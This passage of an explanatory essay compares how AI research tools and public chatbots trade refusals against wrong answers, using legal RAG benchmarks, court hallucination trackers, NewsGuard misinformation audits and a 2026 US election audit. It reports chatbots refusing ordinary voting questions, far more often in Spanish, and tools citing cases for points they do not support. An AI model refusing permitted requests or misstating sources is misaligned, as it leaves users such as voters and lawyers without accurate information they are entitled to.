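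A high rate of incomplete answers didn't guarantee that a tool's remaining answers were reliable. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers most often, to more than 60% of the queries, while Lexis+ AI answered 65% accurately. Both hallucinated on about 17%, so more than two fifths of Ask Practical Law AI's complete answers were wrong, compared with about one fifth of Lexis+ AI's. "Incomplete" covers both refusals and answers without a supporting source, and the products search different collections, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of declining to answer.

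Kim and Lee, summarising earlier research, list four causes of legal errors: poor retrieval, legal authority that doesn't apply to the case, faulty reasoning, and accepting the user's mistaken premise. Better search would help most with the first. It might help with the second, since a retriever can return a similar case from the wrong court, but the model should also detect the mismatch.

Kim and Lee compared 12 combinations of retriever, reranker and model on Korean finance questions. Combinations with better ranking tended to produce more answers that matched the experts' conclusions, while those that found more of the relevant laws in the top 200 results tended to produce fewer. The second result is weak evidence against thorough searching, because the model read only the top 20.

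*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), by a Stanford team, tested newer products from the same two vendors. These tools survey the laws of all fifty US states, so the test isn't a repeat of the earlier one. Each of the 1,647 questions was whether a given state has a particular rule on unemployment insurance. The answer key came from attorneys at the US Department of Labor. STARA is a research tool that some of the same researchers had helped to develop.

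| System | Accuracy | Share of existing rules it found | Share of reported rules that existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 91% | 50% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 29% | 69% |
| Ordinary RAG | 66% | 81% | 57% |
| STARA | 83% | 87% | 76% |

Westlaw AI reported many rules that didn't exist, while Lexis+ AI missed most of those that did. Lexis+ AI returned a list of states, and the researchers counted every state missing from the list as a "no". One question was whether a state may deduct overpaid food benefits from unemployment payments. The list omitted both Alabama, which allows this, and Alaska, which doesn't. A lawyer who reads the list can't tell whether the tool checked a missing state's law and ruled it out or failed to find the law. Such an omission is worse than "I don't know" because the lawyer can mistake it for a "no".

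The scores probably make the commercial tools look somewhat worse than they are. When Afane and colleagues checked STARA's apparent errors, they found that many were valid rules the government attorneys had overlooked, and correcting for these raised its accuracy to 92%. They didn't correct the other tools' scores this way. Westlaw AI also accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut most of the background. The researchers found both retrieval failures and reasoning errors, such as misread exceptions to a rule. An insurer's assistant could likewise fail to retrieve an exclusion clause or misread it.

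### Wrong citations that reached a court

Courts keep better records of mistaken AI answers than most institutions do. According to Demir, a US federal court reviewed filings in October 2026 whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them. A public tracker that Demir cites has recorded AI hallucinations in 2,203 court matters, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 matters, a filing cited a real authority for a point that it doesn't support. Checking that the case exists wouldn't catch this error, and a source beside the wrong answer makes the answer more convincing.

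A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described the same problem. Asked whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence, a commercial tool might reply that the state's courts are split and cite a case for the conditions that apply. But in this lawyer's experience, the case often doesn't contain what the tool attributed to it. The lawyer caught the error by reading the case, which whoever wrote the federal filings had not done.

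Because of these errors, somebody has to check the citations, courts have to hold hearings, and appellate judges have imposed fees and fines and referred lawyers to the bar. But the tracker covers only errors that somebody noticed, and it mixes commercial research tools with general chatbots, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate. A rising count may partly reflect greater use of AI or closer checking. It also doesn't show whether lawyers would have done better with a tool that declined to answer, since some might have gone to the library and others to a free chatbot.

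Demir measured the trade-off directly, though in a test rather than in legal practice. The models had to choose which holding, or legal ruling, a court had cited a case for. Demir removed the correct holding from 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, which made "none of these" the right choice. Six ordinary language models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those questions. Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, did so in 30%.

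Because of that caution, Jev chose "none" 26.2% of the time when the correct holding was present, compared with less than 8% for each ordinary model. Compared with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most cautious of those models, Jev made about 130 fewer wrong picks on questions without a correct holding but rejected at least 660 more questions that had one. That is at least five needless lookups for each wrong pick avoided, not counting any other errors that Jev's caution prevented. Those extra lookups may be worthwhile for a court filing but might not be for a lawyer's early background reading.

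### Public chatbots and falling refusal rates

Members of the public have no colleague or judge to check a chatbot's answers. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has begun benchmarking these products. For its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, it asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff marked the repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

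Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented outdated figures or policies as current, and several gave rules for one part of the UK as though they applied everywhere. Asking the questions daily is the most useful feature of the design, because a single test could produce unusually good or bad answers. Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate how often the public gets wrong answers, and the criteria don't measure what readers did with the answers.

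NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, has tracked chatbots' refusals and false answers over time by testing them on false claims circulating in the news. *Which AI chatbot spews the most false information?* (Desmarais, 2025) describes how each audit puts ten claims to every chatbot, each in a neutral wording, a leading one and one that a malicious user might choose. The figures for August 2024 and August 2025 come from NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), and those in between come from its June and July 2025 reports.

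| Audit | Repeated the false claim | Gave no answer | Corrected the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

NewsGuard attributes the rise in false answers to a trade-off in which chatbots gained web search and stopped declining to answer, but the search results included propaganda and other unreliable pages. Between the two Augusts, the share of refusals fell by 31 percentage points, while false answers rose by 17 points and corrections by 14.

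Whether that was an improvement depends on the penalty for an error. With a penalty of k, as in the scoring rule described earlier, the chatbots of August 2024 score an average of 0.51 − 0.18k and those of August 2025 score 0.65 − 0.35k. The two are equal at k ≈ 0.82, so the older, more cautious results are better if a false answer does at least as much harm as a correction does good. NewsGuard also publishes a "fail rate" that counts refusals and false answers equally, and it improved from 49% to 35%.

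But the refusals may not explain the change. In July 2025, the chatbots declined only 5% of the time and still repeated few false claims. The claims differ from month to month, and some are harder to check because reliable reports appear late. According to individual results reported by The Decoder, none of the ten chatbots declined in August 2025, yet their rates of false answers ranged from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's chatbot. Perplexity had corrected every claim a year earlier, without declining any, and its rate of false answers still rose from zero to 47%. Something else must have changed, perhaps the claims or the pages that its search returned.

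Later results don't show a steady decline either. In NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* for January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated slightly more than 28% of the claims. In a July 2026 test that NewsGuard ran with the US broadcaster NPR, six chatbots with web access corrected about three quarters of another set of false narratives. A chatbot that has better sources, or evaluates them better, can apparently answer more questions without repeating more falsehoods.

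### Voters who get no answer

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned an audit of seven AI services that included questions about how to vote. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of the answers to these questions in an October sample were inaccurate or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step.

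Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated about one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. Error rates varied more by service than by question. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. OpenAI and Anthropic dispute parts of the findings. The audit recorded answers but didn't follow voters, so nobody knows how many people missed a deadline because of a wrong answer.

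The audit also found that users who asked in Spanish were much more likely to get no answer. In Arizona, Nevada and Texas, the researchers asked four questions in both English and Spanish. On voting, 32% of the Spanish replies were refusals, error messages or blank, compared with 14% of the English ones. The rules are the same whichever language a voter uses, so the stakes can't justify the difference. A shortage of official sources in Spanish may explain part of it, since only 15% of the official sources cited in Spanish answers were in Spanish.

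Refusing to give a registration deadline can keep a voter from registering, just as giving a wrong one can. The harm depends on where the voter looks next. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the July test run with NewsGuard, compared chatbots with ordinary search engines. A search counted as a failure if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the false story. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, although the AI summaries above search results failed more often. For questions like these, people sent from a chatbot to a search page would on average be slightly worse informed. Google objected that such questions are rare, and a voter looking for a deadline would usually find the election office's own page.

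In the British study *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), people learned about as much from a chatbot as from searching for themselves. A chatbot's refusal may therefore delay a voter by only a few minutes if they then search for the answer. But a voter who takes the refusal to mean that the information doesn't exist, or who asks on the last day of registration, could end up unable to vote.
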